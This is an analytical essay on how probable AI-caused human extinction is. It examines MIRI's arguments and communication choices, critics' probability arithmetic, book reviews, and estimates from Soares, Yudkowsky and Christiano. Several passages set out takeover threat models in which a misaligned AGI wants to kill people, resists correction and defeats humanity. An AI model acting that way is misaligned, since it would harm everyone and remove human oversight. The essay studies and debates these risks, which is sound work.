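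Harms answers that saying the figures are conditional doesn't make them so. If ordinary training failed to make powerful AI safe, that would be evidence that alignment is harder than Bentham's Bulldog thought, so the chance that better methods will work should fall, perhaps well below 70 percent. If those methods failed too, the people in charge might be less capable than he hoped, which would make a timely shutdown less likely. With 40 and 30 percent for these two middle stages instead of 70 and 60, the risk rises from 2.6 to about 9 percent. The replacement figures are invented, but they show that a modest allowance for correlation more than triples his answer and still leaves it far below MIRI's.

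Harms also objects that the blogger's stages leave out other routes to disaster. Someone could use an aligned AI to build a weapon that kills everyone, or people trying to keep up with competitors could gradually hand over power to machines. Bentham's Bulldog counts misuse separately, at about 8 percent, and his 2.6 percent covers only misalignment. Harms's point is that the book's title would be true whichever route led to disaster.

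An example from Harms shows that the fallacy can also make disaster look too likely. To survive the next hundred years with ASI, humanity has to survive each year in turn. Someone who knows little about a distant year like 2093 might give every year a seemingly safe 99 percent chance of survival, which leaves only a 37 percent chance of surviving all hundred. But 99 percent is much too low for 2093, because a civilisation that has lived with ASI for 67 years has probably solved the problem.

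### Hurdles that stand or fall together

Soares expected critics to turn his objection to Carlsmith against his own list. The rule he used there would give humanity a 1 in 32,768 chance of clearing fifteen hurdles at 50 percent each, however easy or hard they really were. He accepts that multiplying the probabilities this way would be wrong because the conditions are correlated, mostly "through the fact that the world is derpy" (incompetent). A civilisation that can clear one hurdle is more likely to clear the others.

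Suppose humanity's survival requires three conditions, each 30 percent likely. If they're independent, humanity survives with probability 0.3³, or 2.7 percent.

Now suppose there's a 20 percent chance that humanity turns out to be competent, in which case each condition is 80 percent likely. Otherwise each is only 17.5 percent likely. Each condition still has an overall probability of 30 percent, since 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.175 = 0.3. But the chance that all three hold is now

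0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.175³ ≈ 0.102 + 0.004,

or about 10.7 percent. Survival is four times as likely as before, although nobody has changed their mind about any single condition. About 96 percent of the hope comes from the possibility that humanity is competent.

The difference is much larger for longer lists. With ten conditions instead of three, the chance of survival is 0.0006 percent if the conditions are independent and 2.1 percent in the version with a common cause, which is more than 3,000 times as high. Adding conditions is therefore a poor way to justify more confidence in doom unless they are shown to be independent.

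Soares draws nearly the same conclusion. He says that however many extra problems there are, his estimate of survival can't fall below the probability that he's wrong about humanity's future competence. That is slightly too strong, because even a competent civilisation might fail, as it does about half the time in the example. Still, his confidence depends much more on one judgement about competence than on the length of the list. With the example's other figures unchanged, ruin is at least 95 percent likely only if the chance of a competent humanity is below about 9 percent.

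He says the one known factor that could undermine his whole argument is humanity rapidly becoming much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. His main evidence that it won't is the American government's response to COVID, including a ban on private testing and the confiscation of protective equipment that states had bought. He also suspects that people place their hopes in whichever field they know least. Engineers can see that the technical work is in a bad state but assume that policy experts have things under control, while policy experts see the problems in policy and assume that the engineers do.

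This evidence is relevant, but it seems too thin to show that the chance of competence is below 9 percent. Carlsmith pointed to the much stronger reaction to nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He also noted that some kinds of incompetence would help. For example, a public that overreacts to small accidents or a government that overregulates a new technology would slow AI down.

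The conditions also all come from Soares's picture of how AI will develop. If that picture is wrong, several of them may turn out to be unnecessary at once, and Soares allows some chance of this. Aryeh Englander raised the issue with Yudkowsky in a conversation that Bensinger quotes. Englander could see why uncertainty within Yudkowsky's model wouldn't make survival more likely, just as a person who doesn't know how rockets work shouldn't expect to reach the Moon. But other researchers have different models, many of which imply much less risk, and Englander thought that giving them some weight should lower the estimate of the risk.

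Yudkowsky answered that recruiting more optimists with more theories can't make a flying machine fly. He added that every doomed world would contain people saying that everything is fine, so somebody who updates on what they say could never notice being doomed. He is right that the mere existence of optimists is little evidence either way, because they would exist whether or not their optimism was justified. But Englander was asking about the chance that some of them are correct, which depends on how good their arguments are. One of them may have understood a reason the machine will fly that Yudkowsky hasn't.

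Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions to get the chance of survival also assumes that humanity is certain to die if any condition fails. In his review of Carlsmith, Soares gave a deliberately simple example in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which he said were not his own, give a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if not all three conditions held. For instance, a mediocre research community could solve an easy problem. If humanity had a 20 percent chance of survival when at least one condition fails, its total chance would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2, or 38 percent.

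### The premise that the AI wins

Soares's list also has a gap, because its conditions only describe how people might avoid building or releasing a misaligned AGI. For ruin to follow when those conditions fail, the AGI must also have a goal that would lead it to kill or disempower everyone, and it must succeed. In a comment under Soares's post, titotal found it concerning that Soares treats an early rogue AI's victory over humanity as nearly certain without even listing it as a premise. In a related complaint, titotal said that Soares equates a failure of alignment with an existential disaster, when an AI could do things its developers don't want without wiping anyone out.

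Bensinger replied with reasons for expecting the AI to win. He thinks human intelligence is poor by any absolute standard. Evolution never selected human brains for science, which they do as a side effect of other abilities, and an ordinary person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in under a second. He also cited Go, where a professional last beat the best AI only a year after an AI first beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero surpassed what humans had learned in about 2,500 years of study after playing against itself for roughly 72 hours.

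This is a good reason to expect AI to become much better than people at science. It's weaker evidence about who would win a conflict, because Go players start with equal resources and AlphaGo Zero could practise millions of complete games. An AI trying to defeat humanity would start with fewer resources and couldn't rehearse the whole attempt. Bensinger may still be right, because a large enough advantage in science could make up for both disadvantages.

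Whoever is right about that, titotal's objection means that the probability of ruin is the chance that people fail to prevent a misaligned AGI, multiplied by w, the probability that the AGI then causes ruin. Suppose humanity has a 2.7 percent chance of clearing every hurdle, as in the first example, and w is 80 percent, the figure Bentham's Bulldog uses for the AI's ability to win. The chance of ruin is then 0.973 × 0.8, or about 78 percent. However many hurdles Soares adds, that chance can't exceed 80 percent. Near-certainty therefore requires a separate argument that the AI would almost certainly win.

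### Which steps must all hold

The forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks AI risk is more conjunctive than disjunctive. When a sensible breakdown such as Carlsmith's produces a low number, he says, the method may be biased, but disaster may also really require several things to happen. For example, an AI might cause a great catastrophe without causing extinction, so those look like two steps. He thinks a fair-minded person should give some weight to each explanation, and he objects that people in his social circle tend to treat Soares's criticism as if it had refuted every staged estimate. He also complained that Soares lists what he believes has to go right but gives little argument that all of it is necessary.

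Disaster and survival can each require several things to happen. A house burns down only if a fire starts and nobody puts it out in time, but putting it out may require a working smoke alarm, a quick phone call and a fire engine that isn't stuck in traffic. People who list only the steps towards disaster will tend to underestimate the danger, while those who list only the steps towards rescue will tend to overestimate it. Soares said in his review that the difficult task is to reconcile the two accounts.

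Bensinger came close to doing that in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). The philosopher David Chalmers had asked for the argument as a set of premises and a conclusion. Bensinger supplied one, with the warning that it was his own version and that people's real reasons for expecting ruin are many separate pieces of evidence. It concerns "STEM-level AGI", which can reason about all the hard sciences at least as well as people can. Without breakthroughs in alignment, he argues, three things hold as "strong defaults":

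- Such an AGI will want to kill all humans if it can, provided that it understands its situation and doesn't value human survival for its own sake.
- It won't value human survival for its own sake.
- Developers will soon make it capable enough to understand its situation and to kill everyone, unless there is a breakthrough in global coordination.

He adds a premise he calls Inadequacy, that there will very likely be no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination before somebody invents this kind of AGI. He then reaches his conclusion through Conditional Ruin, the premise that if the others are all true, early AGI will very likely kill everyone.

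The argument depends on all three defaults and Inadequacy. It fails if an AGI would leave people alone, would value their survival, or couldn't kill them. The third default also contains the premise that titotal found missing from Soares's list. Inadequacy itself requires both alignment research and global coordination to fall short. Bensinger notes that this is a stronger claim than he needs, since a breakthrough might not be enough to save anyone. But if either kind of breakthrough would be enough, humanity needs only one of them to survive.

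The arithmetic that Bentham's Bulldog applied to his own stages also applies here. If each of the four is 95 percent likely given the others, the probability that all four hold is about 81 percent. For the whole argument to reach 95 percent, each has to be nearly 99 percent likely. MIRI's researchers may well believe that, and they may have good reasons, but calling the risk disjunctive doesn't justify it.

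Bensinger acknowledges that a critic could accept the three strong defaults but deny that together they make extinction very likely. He says he could respond by switching to a probabilistic argument or by stipulating that "strong default" means strong enough for the conclusion to follow. The stipulation makes the argument valid but doesn't settle the disagreement, because the critic can then deny that the defaults are that strong. A probabilistic argument would require probabilities, which MIRI's researchers usually prefer not to give.

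Some parts of the argument are disjunctive. Bensinger expects many developers to be able to build dangerous AGI within a few years of the first, and only one of them has to be careless. If ten developers each had an independent 20 percent chance of releasing a misaligned AGI, the chance that at least one would do so is 89 percent. He also thinks AI could surpass human scientists in several ways, including speed, mathematical ability and the use of more hardware, any of which could be enough. These points make particular steps more likely, but they can't make up for a doubtful step elsewhere. If an AGI turned out to value human survival by default, the number of companies that had built one would matter much less.

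Jack Rabuck, a listener whose comments Bensinger quotes, noticed the same disagreement in a four-hour interview between Yudkowsky and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel kept calling human extinction a "wild" conclusion. Rabuck thought Patel saw extinction as requiring a long series of steps, so that humanity survives if any one of them fails. Yudkowsky thought survival required the long series of steps, so each man thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. Listing more steps would not have settled who was right, because they disagreed about what happens if nobody does anything special.

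### How far the structure goes without probabilities

If survival requires meeting every condition on a list, humanity can't be more likely to survive than to meet the hardest condition. If one necessary condition has only a 3 percent chance of being met, survival has at most a 3 percent chance, whatever happens with the rest. Soares could then argue for near-certainty from that condition alone, and the others on his list would add very little to his case.

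If no single condition is that unlikely, the limit is much looser. If survival requires three conditions that are each 30 percent likely, its probability could be anywhere from zero, if all three can never occur together, to 30 percent, if they always do. The true figure depends on how strongly the conditions are correlated, which the list doesn't show. By the same rule, ruin can't be more likely than the least likely step it requires.

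Someone who hears Soares's argument for the first time should probably become more worried, especially if they had assumed that survival is the default and disaster would take a long run of bad luck. To become nearly certain of disaster, they would have to accept that at least one condition for survival is almost impossible to meet, or that the conditions are hard to meet and largely independent. They would also have to be nearly sure that a misaligned AI would defeat humanity. These claims concern alignment research, human institutions and the power of intelligence, and MIRI has to defend each one separately.

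## Whether categorical language informs or misleads the public

MIRI's researchers can defend each of these claims in an essay, but most people will only hear the one-sentence version, that everyone dies. Whether it informs or misleads them depends on what they take it to mean, which may differ from what MIRI meant.

### Why MIRI speaks bluntly

MIRI (2024) explained its reasons in a communications strategy published that May. MIRI aims to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Gretta Duleba, then its communications manager, writes that policymakers mostly work by compromise, so the usual political process would probably weaken any bill too much for it to keep humanity alive. MIRI thinks policymakers will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that building misaligned smarter-than-human systems "will kill everyone, including their children".

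MIRI's main audience is policymakers and their staff. It also wants to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience. It wants to reach the general public because elected politicians want to please voters. It still talks to technical readers, partly because it wants to be held to a high standard and thinks only they can do that.

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. Duleba answers that many other organisations already do this, and that many of their staff privately agree with MIRI but water the message down in public. Duleba also argues that audiences know when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message will motivate a step as big as a worldwide shutdown. Duleba accepts that MIRI may lose some invitations by being blunt and that it is very likely making some mistakes.

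That December, MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode* (2024), a post by a former English teacher who had joined the team, said its writers try to sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants "(and no more)", ask for what they think is needed instead of haggling, and express their uncertainty. The post also puts three statements side by side: water flows downhill, a big enough pile of enriched uranium goes critical, and powerful AIs built with existing methods "will pursue goals incompatible with our survival". Someone new to the subject couldn't tell from the wording that physicists have tested the first two many times, while many AI researchers would dispute the third.

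Soares made a more personal case in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which MIRI published in mid-2025. He uses "courage" to mean naming the danger one believes in, and says a person can do this while being polite and telling a senator that they don't have to agree. Someone who fears superintelligence but talks to officials only about terrorists making bioweapons lacks courage in this sense. In the comments on the LessWrong copy, he adds that a person who leans towards a risk above 90 percent shouldn't give a "wobbly" answer just to avoid looking overconfident to colleagues who say 25 percent.

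MIRI's strategy explains why its statements are so alarming and explicit, but not why they lack numbers. None of these documents includes an instruction to avoid probabilities, and a MIRI spokesperson could tell a senator "I think there's a 95 percent chance that this kills your children" without breaking any of the rules above. MIRI's staff don't say they leave out percentages because "95 percent" sounds weaker than "everyone dies", and Yudkowsky was objecting to invented numbers in 2008, long before MIRI had a public campaign.

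### Rounding up to certainty

One defence of categorical language is that it's ordinary rounding. In a discussion that followed the 2024 strategy, a critic doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares were committed to the claim that AI will kill everyone. Someone replied that a person who thinks an event is 99.99 percent likely can reasonably save words by saying it will happen, as long as they give their honest estimate whenever asked.

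People do state near-certain things without qualification, and nobody says that the sun will very likely rise tomorrow. But it's unclear how likely a claim must be before the qualifier can be dropped. The listener hears the same sentence whether the speaker has left out a 1 in 10,000 exception or a 1 in 10 exception. In that discussion, the critic would accept "will kill literally everyone" from anybody who put the chance above 75 percent, while a member of MIRI's staff wouldn't feel comfortable with language that confident if they saw even a 10 percent chance that some humans would be left alive.

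If Yudkowsky and Soares are as sure as their phrase "overwhelmingly more likely" suggests, the rounding defence applies to them, but it doesn't apply to everyone who likes the book. In *The title is reasonable*, a long defence on LessWrong, Raemon (2025) calls the title probably true but puts the chance that everyone would die at only about 60 percent, and the chance of the broader possibility that the results would be "unrecoverably catastrophic" at about 80 percent. Raemon argues that Yudkowsky and Soares are entitled to use the title because they sincerely believe it and made no obvious mistakes in reaching it. Raemon would also welcome someone publicly arguing that everyone *probably* dies but it's hard to know, if they earnestly believe that.

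A flat statement can convey a strong belief better than a hedge. In the climate experiments described earlier, readers took "very likely" to mean a probability much closer to 50 percent than the writers intended. Suppose an author is 97 percent sure. A reader who hears "very likely" and thinks of 65 percent is off by 32 points, while one who hears "everyone will die" and thinks of 100 percent is off by 3. If the author is 80 percent sure, the two errors are 15 and 20 points, so the hedge is slightly more accurate. The title is therefore a fairly good guide to what its authors believe if their credence is very high, though a percentage would be better.

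### A claim about the world

Harms defends the book differently. He separates its claim about the world from how confident readers should be in it, and argues in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that it makes no sense to criticise an idea because the evidence for it is inconclusive, since that is a problem with the evidence. For example, a patient may have an infection even if the doctor can't yet prove it.

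In a later exchange, Harms qualified this by saying that weak evidence does count against a hypothesis that predicts strong evidence. The lack of agreement among people who have studied the question would be a problem for the hypothesis that everyone's death is *obvious*, but not for the bare claim that everyone dies, which doesn't predict agreement. The distinction is fair, but Yudkowsky and Soares also describe extinction as an easy call. If it were as easy as predicting that ice will melt in hot water, one would expect more agreement among people who know the arguments. Their disagreement is a reason to doubt that the call is easy, even if it is correct.

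Harms also points out that Bentham's Bulldog knows almost nothing about the experiences that made Yudkowsky and Soares so pessimistic, and most of the book's readers don't either. The online supplement describes workshops where mathematicians tried to work out how to build an AI that lets people correct its mistakes, and nobody had a really good idea. Raemon thinks it was an error not to mention this in the book, because readers will wonder why the authors are "so damn confident". The book is short and gives only part of the reason for the conclusion in its title, which is based on decades of work.

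### What the title leaves out

Readers can misjudge the scope of the claim as well as its strength. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, complained under Raemon's post that the book's defenders retreat to a narrow version of the thesis, in which somebody builds superintelligence directly with today's methods and understanding. He thinks the intended claim is much broader: everyone will die on the present course, barring a miracle or a pause of perhaps 15 years or more. Greenblatt expects AI systems to do a huge amount of research before anyone builds superintelligence, so the methods may be very different by then. If those earlier systems were well aligned, he guesses things would turn out fine.

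Raemon replied that a little more progress at the current rate clearly wouldn't count as a different method by the book's standards, but conceded that people can reasonably disagree about how different the methods must be. The book's title doesn't mention methods, so someone who sees only the cover can't take part in this argument.

The word "everyone" is also in dispute. The critic in the 2024 discussion argued that keeping a good number of people alive and happy might take less than a millionth of a superintelligence's resources. An AI that cared about humans even slightly, or that expected to gain from a trade, might use that much. The critic quoted an earlier remark by Soares that he was "not trying to argue with high confidence" against humanity getting a small future, for example in an alien zoo. Soares said he hadn't thought much about the details, because they mattered little compared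 with losing the rest of the universe.

The MIRI staff member answered that AI keeping a few flourishing humans around forever is "incredibly unlikely", and doubted that Yudkowsky or Soares would give it a double-digit probability. The staff member also said that if MIRI ever came to expect people to survive, it should change its message, even to a less punchy one.

This dispute hardly affects whether to build superintelligence, as the critic agreed. An outcome in which AI kills billions of people and keeps the rest in a zoo is reason enough to stop. But Soares's remark suggests that, at least when he made it, he was less sure that everyone would die than that humans would lose control. "Everyone loses", which Raemon suggested while admitting that it doesn't quite work as a title, would have been easier to defend than "everyone dies".

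### Whether certainty costs credibility

A commenter under *Communications in Hard Mode* pleaded with MIRI not to lead with its most extreme claim. In the commenter's view, a 50 percent chance of everyone dying is alarming enough, and telling people that some experts say 99 percent and others say 1 percent conveys roughly that. The commenter argued that near-certainty lets opponents ignore the danger and mock the "doomers" for claiming to know more than anyone can, or accuse them of exaggerating on purpose. The public then hears experts argue about whether 99 percent is absurd, instead of hearing the simpler point that nobody should build a smarter species without knowing that it's safe.

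Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher, made a similar point under Raemon's post before he had finished the book. He took its thesis to be that death is more than 98 percent likely on the current trajectory, which he considered unreasonable for something so complex and unknown. He thought "more than 20 percent" was highly defensible and would support many of the same conclusions. A claim of 98 percent leaves only 2 percent for all the ways it could be wrong, so a critic needs only a few plausible doubts to rebut it. Nanda still thought the book was probably good on balance and that its authors were acting reasonably given their beliefs.

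He's right that 20 percent would be enough for many purposes. On the earlier calculation, going ahead at that level of risk makes sense only if extinction is less than four times as bad as success is good, and few people would accept that. Lower figures have drawbacks, though. The commenter who recommended 50 percent added in an edit that some people would respond to it with "roll the dice". Another reader, responding to Soares, warned that people constantly hear they should worry about tiny chances of huge consequences, and have learned to ignore such warnings. That is a much bigger problem for someone who says 1 percent than for someone who says 20.

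A MIRI employee, speaking personally, also defended the language as honest, telling the commenter that "we're really not sure" is a bad thing to say if you really are sure, and that MIRI has never claimed to speak for the whole field. Raemon adds that Yudkowsky and Soares toned themselves down for about eight years on other people's advice and think it went badly. It would be dishonest for them to claim a doubt they don't feel, but they could truthfully say that they are nearly certain and that many experts who share their worry are not. Adding that last clause would remove most of the commenter's objection.

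Another critic of Soares's essay similarly recommended stating the concern plainly and signaling which parts the listener may well doubt. The critic argued that people who treat a contentious belief as obvious make listeners wonder whether the speaker thinks they're stupid, and discourage them from asking why anyone believes it.

### What the reviewers objected to

Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* show how some educated readers understood it. Reason's critic wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares believe AI research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines that will inevitably kill everyone, and demanded extraordinary evidence for this claim. The first "inevitably" is a mistake, since Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book because they think people can still choose not to build such machines. The title expresses certainty only about what happens if someone builds them, but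 the critic seems to have taken it as certainty that someone will.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in *More Was Possible* (2025), knows the field much better and also worries about superintelligence. Collier argues that "the absolute certainty of AI doom" makes sense only if AI jumps suddenly from below human ability to far above it, leaving no chance to learn from mistakes. The authors spend two sentences on this idea in the introduction and never defend it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a fast jump, but Collier doesn't accept this. Collier also objects that the authors reach the same conclusions as they did in 2008, although AI now works quite differently. This objection is related to the charge that nothing could count against their view.

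Collier's criticism is better than the complaint that the authors sound too sure, because it identifies an assumption their confidence may need. But Collier also attributes "absolute certainty" to the authors, who deny it in their online supplement.

The philosopher Will MacAskill also found the book disappointing. In a short review that September, he said it relied on a weak analogy with evolution and an unstated assumption of a sudden jump in AI progress, and that it treated all misalignment as catastrophic. A chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned, but it wouldn't necessarily kill them if it could.

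Transformer's *Book Review* is more sympathetic to the message but harsher about the prose, which it calls "unbearably smug". The reviewer thinks fantasy-novel flourishes make the authors seem less competent, which is a problem when they're asking for an international authority to monitor any cluster of more than eight top-end chips. This complaint is about tone, and a calmer writer could make the same categorical claim. Soares also concedes that seeming arrogant and overconfident can cause backlash, and says the courage he recommends is about content.

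Transformer also quotes a passage from the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung holds more money, until the top one explodes and kills everyone. They admit they are "not sure at all" whether the next rung is the fatal one, so a reader who gets that far learns that they are certain the top rung is fatal but don't know where it is.

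### Experiments and reception

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that offer some evidence on whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust a speaker less. The experiments involved 5,780 people, and one ran on the BBC News website. Participants read about subjects such as migration or global warming. Some saw a figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read in words that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

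In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) studied predictions, which are closer to MIRI's case than the present facts used in those experiments. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range. When they had to choose, they picked the adviser who gave uncertain advice more often than the one who gave certain advice.

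Together these results suggest that Soares is right to warn against hesitant answers, and that stating a number confidently wouldn't reduce trust in MIRI much. "I'm confident that the risk is at least 90 percent" is the kind of statement that did well. But nobody in these studies was being told about their own death, and people can trust an adviser without supporting a worldwide shutdown. An audience told 90 percent might trust the speaker and still do less about the risk than an audience told that everyone will die.

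Soares's evidence that bluntness works comes mostly from the praise the book received before publication. He recalls approaching seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This surprised him, and a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a California AI bill, said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of which views were politically acceptable. But Soares also reports that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Nobody sent a more hedged version of the book to a similar group, so it's impossible to say whether the certainty helped. People can also endorse a book because they think its subject is important, without believing the claim in its title.

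Soares's second case is the bill itself, which he summarizes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised making it much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. The friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for an attempt to regulate a normal industry, since nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He admits that each of them found support for what they already believed, so the episode didn't settle their disagreement.

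*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a New York Times bestseller, and by the end of 2025 millions of people had watched interviews with its authors. MIRI said that several members of Congress had told its staff the book had influenced their thinking, but that it was too early to judge the effect with confidence. In a later recruitment notice, MIRI promised a year of "ambitious experimentation" with "newly receptive audiences". Its plans for 2026 included measuring which arguments and kinds of communication work. The book's sales and the audience for the interviews show that the message reached many people, but not how many came away with an accurate idea of the risk, or whether a less certain title would have sold fewer copies.

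### Christiano in Toronto

Paul Christiano has often given numerical estimates of AI risk, but he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He called that sentence the most important one. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported the warning in Forbes Australia without a numerical probability.

Christiano had given a rough probability. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he said it was hard to say what counts as a high risk, but that AI takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. He hoped the real figure was lower because governments might sharply slow development. He defined takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in control and people can no longer stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die,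 but he didn't say that everyone would.

He also told the audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident", and Newsweek used the claim as its headline, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026). Soares had recommended almost the same sentence a year earlier as an example of courage. The claim sounds like near-certainty, but it can be true at a much lower probability. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there. If a Canadian's chance of dying from AI is p and cancer keeps its share of the remaining deaths, AI is the more likely cause when p is greater than 0.25 × (1 − p), which is true when p is above 20 percent.

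A week later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano for a number. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said the risk of takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more than 10 percent if developers go full speed ahead without precautions. Readers can check that this fits what he said in Toronto, which they could not do if he had only said "high risk". A 10 percent risk in each of three years adds up to about 27 percent, and a 50 percent risk over three years requires about 21 percent a year, although he expects much of the risk to come later.

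Numbers also get simplified on the way to the public. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) accurately quotes Christiano's comparison, that the risk is more like 10 percent than 1, but the headline turns it into an estimate. Someone who thought the risk was 5 or 20 percent could have said the same thing. Even so, the headline would give readers a much better idea of Christiano's view of the coming year than the word "high" would.

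## The numbers they have given, and how their forecasts turned out

MIRI's researchers have given fewer numbers than Christiano, and most of MIRI's come from Soares. Yudkowsky has made forecasts since the 1990s, and the dates for several have passed, but he rarely gave probabilities for them.

### Soares's estimates

In July 2022, Soares, posting as So8res, wrote that ruin from AGI was more than 90 percent likely "in our lifetimes". He counted only misalignment, leaving out misuse because he felt fairly optimistic about how people would behave if they had already solved every other problem. He said his estimate stayed above 90 percent even after allowing for the chance that humanity avoids the alignment problem altogether.

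He added in a footnote that several people had recently thought he was arguing for a small chance of an enormous harm. He actually thought the chance was large, and giving them one number was enough to clear up the misunderstanding.

Three years later Soares told The Times that the probability of extinction was "at least 95%" if current trends continue, according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), from the Armenian news site PanARMENIAN. This figure leaves out the futures in which humanity changes course, so the rise from 90 to 95 doesn't necessarily mean he had become more pessimistic.

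On his podcast in October 2026, Nicholas Thompson, who runs The Atlantic, asked Soares whether he saw more than a 50 percent chance that humans won't be around in ten years. According to Gioino, Soares answered that he saw a chance of "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". Thompson chose the threshold, so the answer fits an estimate of 51 percent as well as one of 90 percent. Soares also compared his confidence to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where he would be sure of the result but less sure which piece would give checkmate. He told Thompson that extinction isn't inevitable.

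He has also rejected other experts' estimates as too low without giving one of his own. Briefly's *Is humanity on a collision course with AI?* quotes him calling estimates of up to 25 percent "wildly optimistic".

Soares has both raised and lowered his estimate over the years in response to evidence about people. Rob Bensinger described the changes in an April 2022 comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed. In 2014 the Financial Times paraphrased Soares as seeing only a 5 percent chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. After a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, he gave humanity a double-digit chance. He lowered it again when the political situation got worse and he decided that some of the key people were less capable than he had thought.

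### The figures people attribute to Yudkowsky

Kevin Roose of The New York Times profiled Yudkowsky in September 2025, in an article that DT Next reprinted in India as *DoomsdAI*. Roose recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI was going to kill him. This is the closest Yudkowsky has come to a precise figure, but Roose is paraphrasing a conversation and gives no date or condition.

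The figure is also strange if one takes it literally. Roose will probably live only a few more decades, so Yudkowsky would have to be at least 99.5 percent sure that somebody will build a lethal AI in that time and that no treaty will prevent it. He calls the arrival date of ASI a hard call, so he shouldn't be that sure. He probably meant the risk if nobody stops the AI companies, or he was speaking loosely.

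Other figures attributed to Yudkowsky are harder to trace. A review in The Guardian put his prediction at "north of 99%". One widely copied online list gives "above 95 percent", with no date, condition or quotation. In *The Problem*, MIRI attributes the "upward of 90%" figure to its research leadership, which presumably includes Yudkowsky, but doesn't give his personal estimate.

In a video, Geoffrey Hinton attributed a figure of 99.999 percent to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, where they write that "five nines would constitute an insane degree of confidence". Their denial rules out Hinton's figure but not Roose's 99.5 percent, because 99.999 percent means odds of 99,999 to 1, about 500 times the odds at 99.5 percent.

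On the same page the two authors give a reason for distrusting p(doom) that isn't in Yudkowsky's thread on X. If most people who expect doom think the world could prevent it but won't, and everyone else takes them to mean that nobody can prevent it, their high numbers could become self-fulfilling by discouraging the effort that would have saved humanity. This is a sensible worry about a single number given without a condition. It applies at least as much to Yudkowsky's 2022 statement that "survival is unattainable".

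The page is mostly a collection of other people's numbers. Hinton gives more than 50 percent, Yoshua Bengio about 20, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety more than 80, up from about 20 two years earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that these figures are close to reality and present them as a sign that experts see an emergency, which is a fair use of them. The page gives no number for Soares, and for Yudkowsky only that he is below 99.999 percent.

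By the time of the profile, Yudkowsky had lost patience with the subject. "Stop making up these numbers," he told Roose, according to DT Next. He said that if the probability is quite large and nobody knows when it will happen, people should deal with it.

### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky's April 2022 post "Death with Dignity" is where many readers think he gave his number. He proposed that people who expect humanity to lose should aim to die with more "dignity", and he defined dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival. Using base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit. If x is the log-odds in bits, the probability of survival is

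1 / (1 + 2⁻ˣ).

On a graph, this makes an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. One more bit raises humanity's chance from 50 to 67 percent at even odds, and from about 0.1 to 0.2 percent at odds of 1 to 1,000, but both improvements count as the same amount of dignity.

Yudkowsky later said that the post "at no point tried to give an absolute number", as *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* records. He never stated an estimate and defended it, but the post does contain absolute numbers. He wrote of doubling humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". If he was rounding to the nearest whole percent, the chance before doubling was below 0.25 percent, and ruin was more than 99.75 percent likely. That would be close to the figure Roose remembers. But Bensinger warned against this reading and gave the "0%" as an example of a phrase that wasn't strictly literal.

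Yudkowsky also said in the post that he had fought hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50 percent, and that he was now trying a little less hard. Someone who cared only about adding bits would have had no reason to ease off as the odds got worse, because a bit is worth the same amount of dignity at any odds. He eased off because the same effort raises the probability of survival much less when that probability is already very low. To decide that, he needed at least a rough idea of the absolute probability.

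### MIRI's answers to the 2021 survey

Bensinger's comment also includes some of the results of his 2021 survey. Of the roughly 117 people he asked, 44 seem to have replied, judging by an entry in PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*. Five of those who replied were MIRI researchers. On the second question, about losses caused by AI systems not doing what their deployers intend, they answered 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent.

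The median answer was 70 percent. The question also covered losses other than extinction, so respondents' estimates for extinction alone must have been the same or lower. But it didn't assume that anyone builds such systems, so the answers include the chance that nobody does. Someone who answered 70 percent could still think extinction is 90 percent likely if the systems are built.

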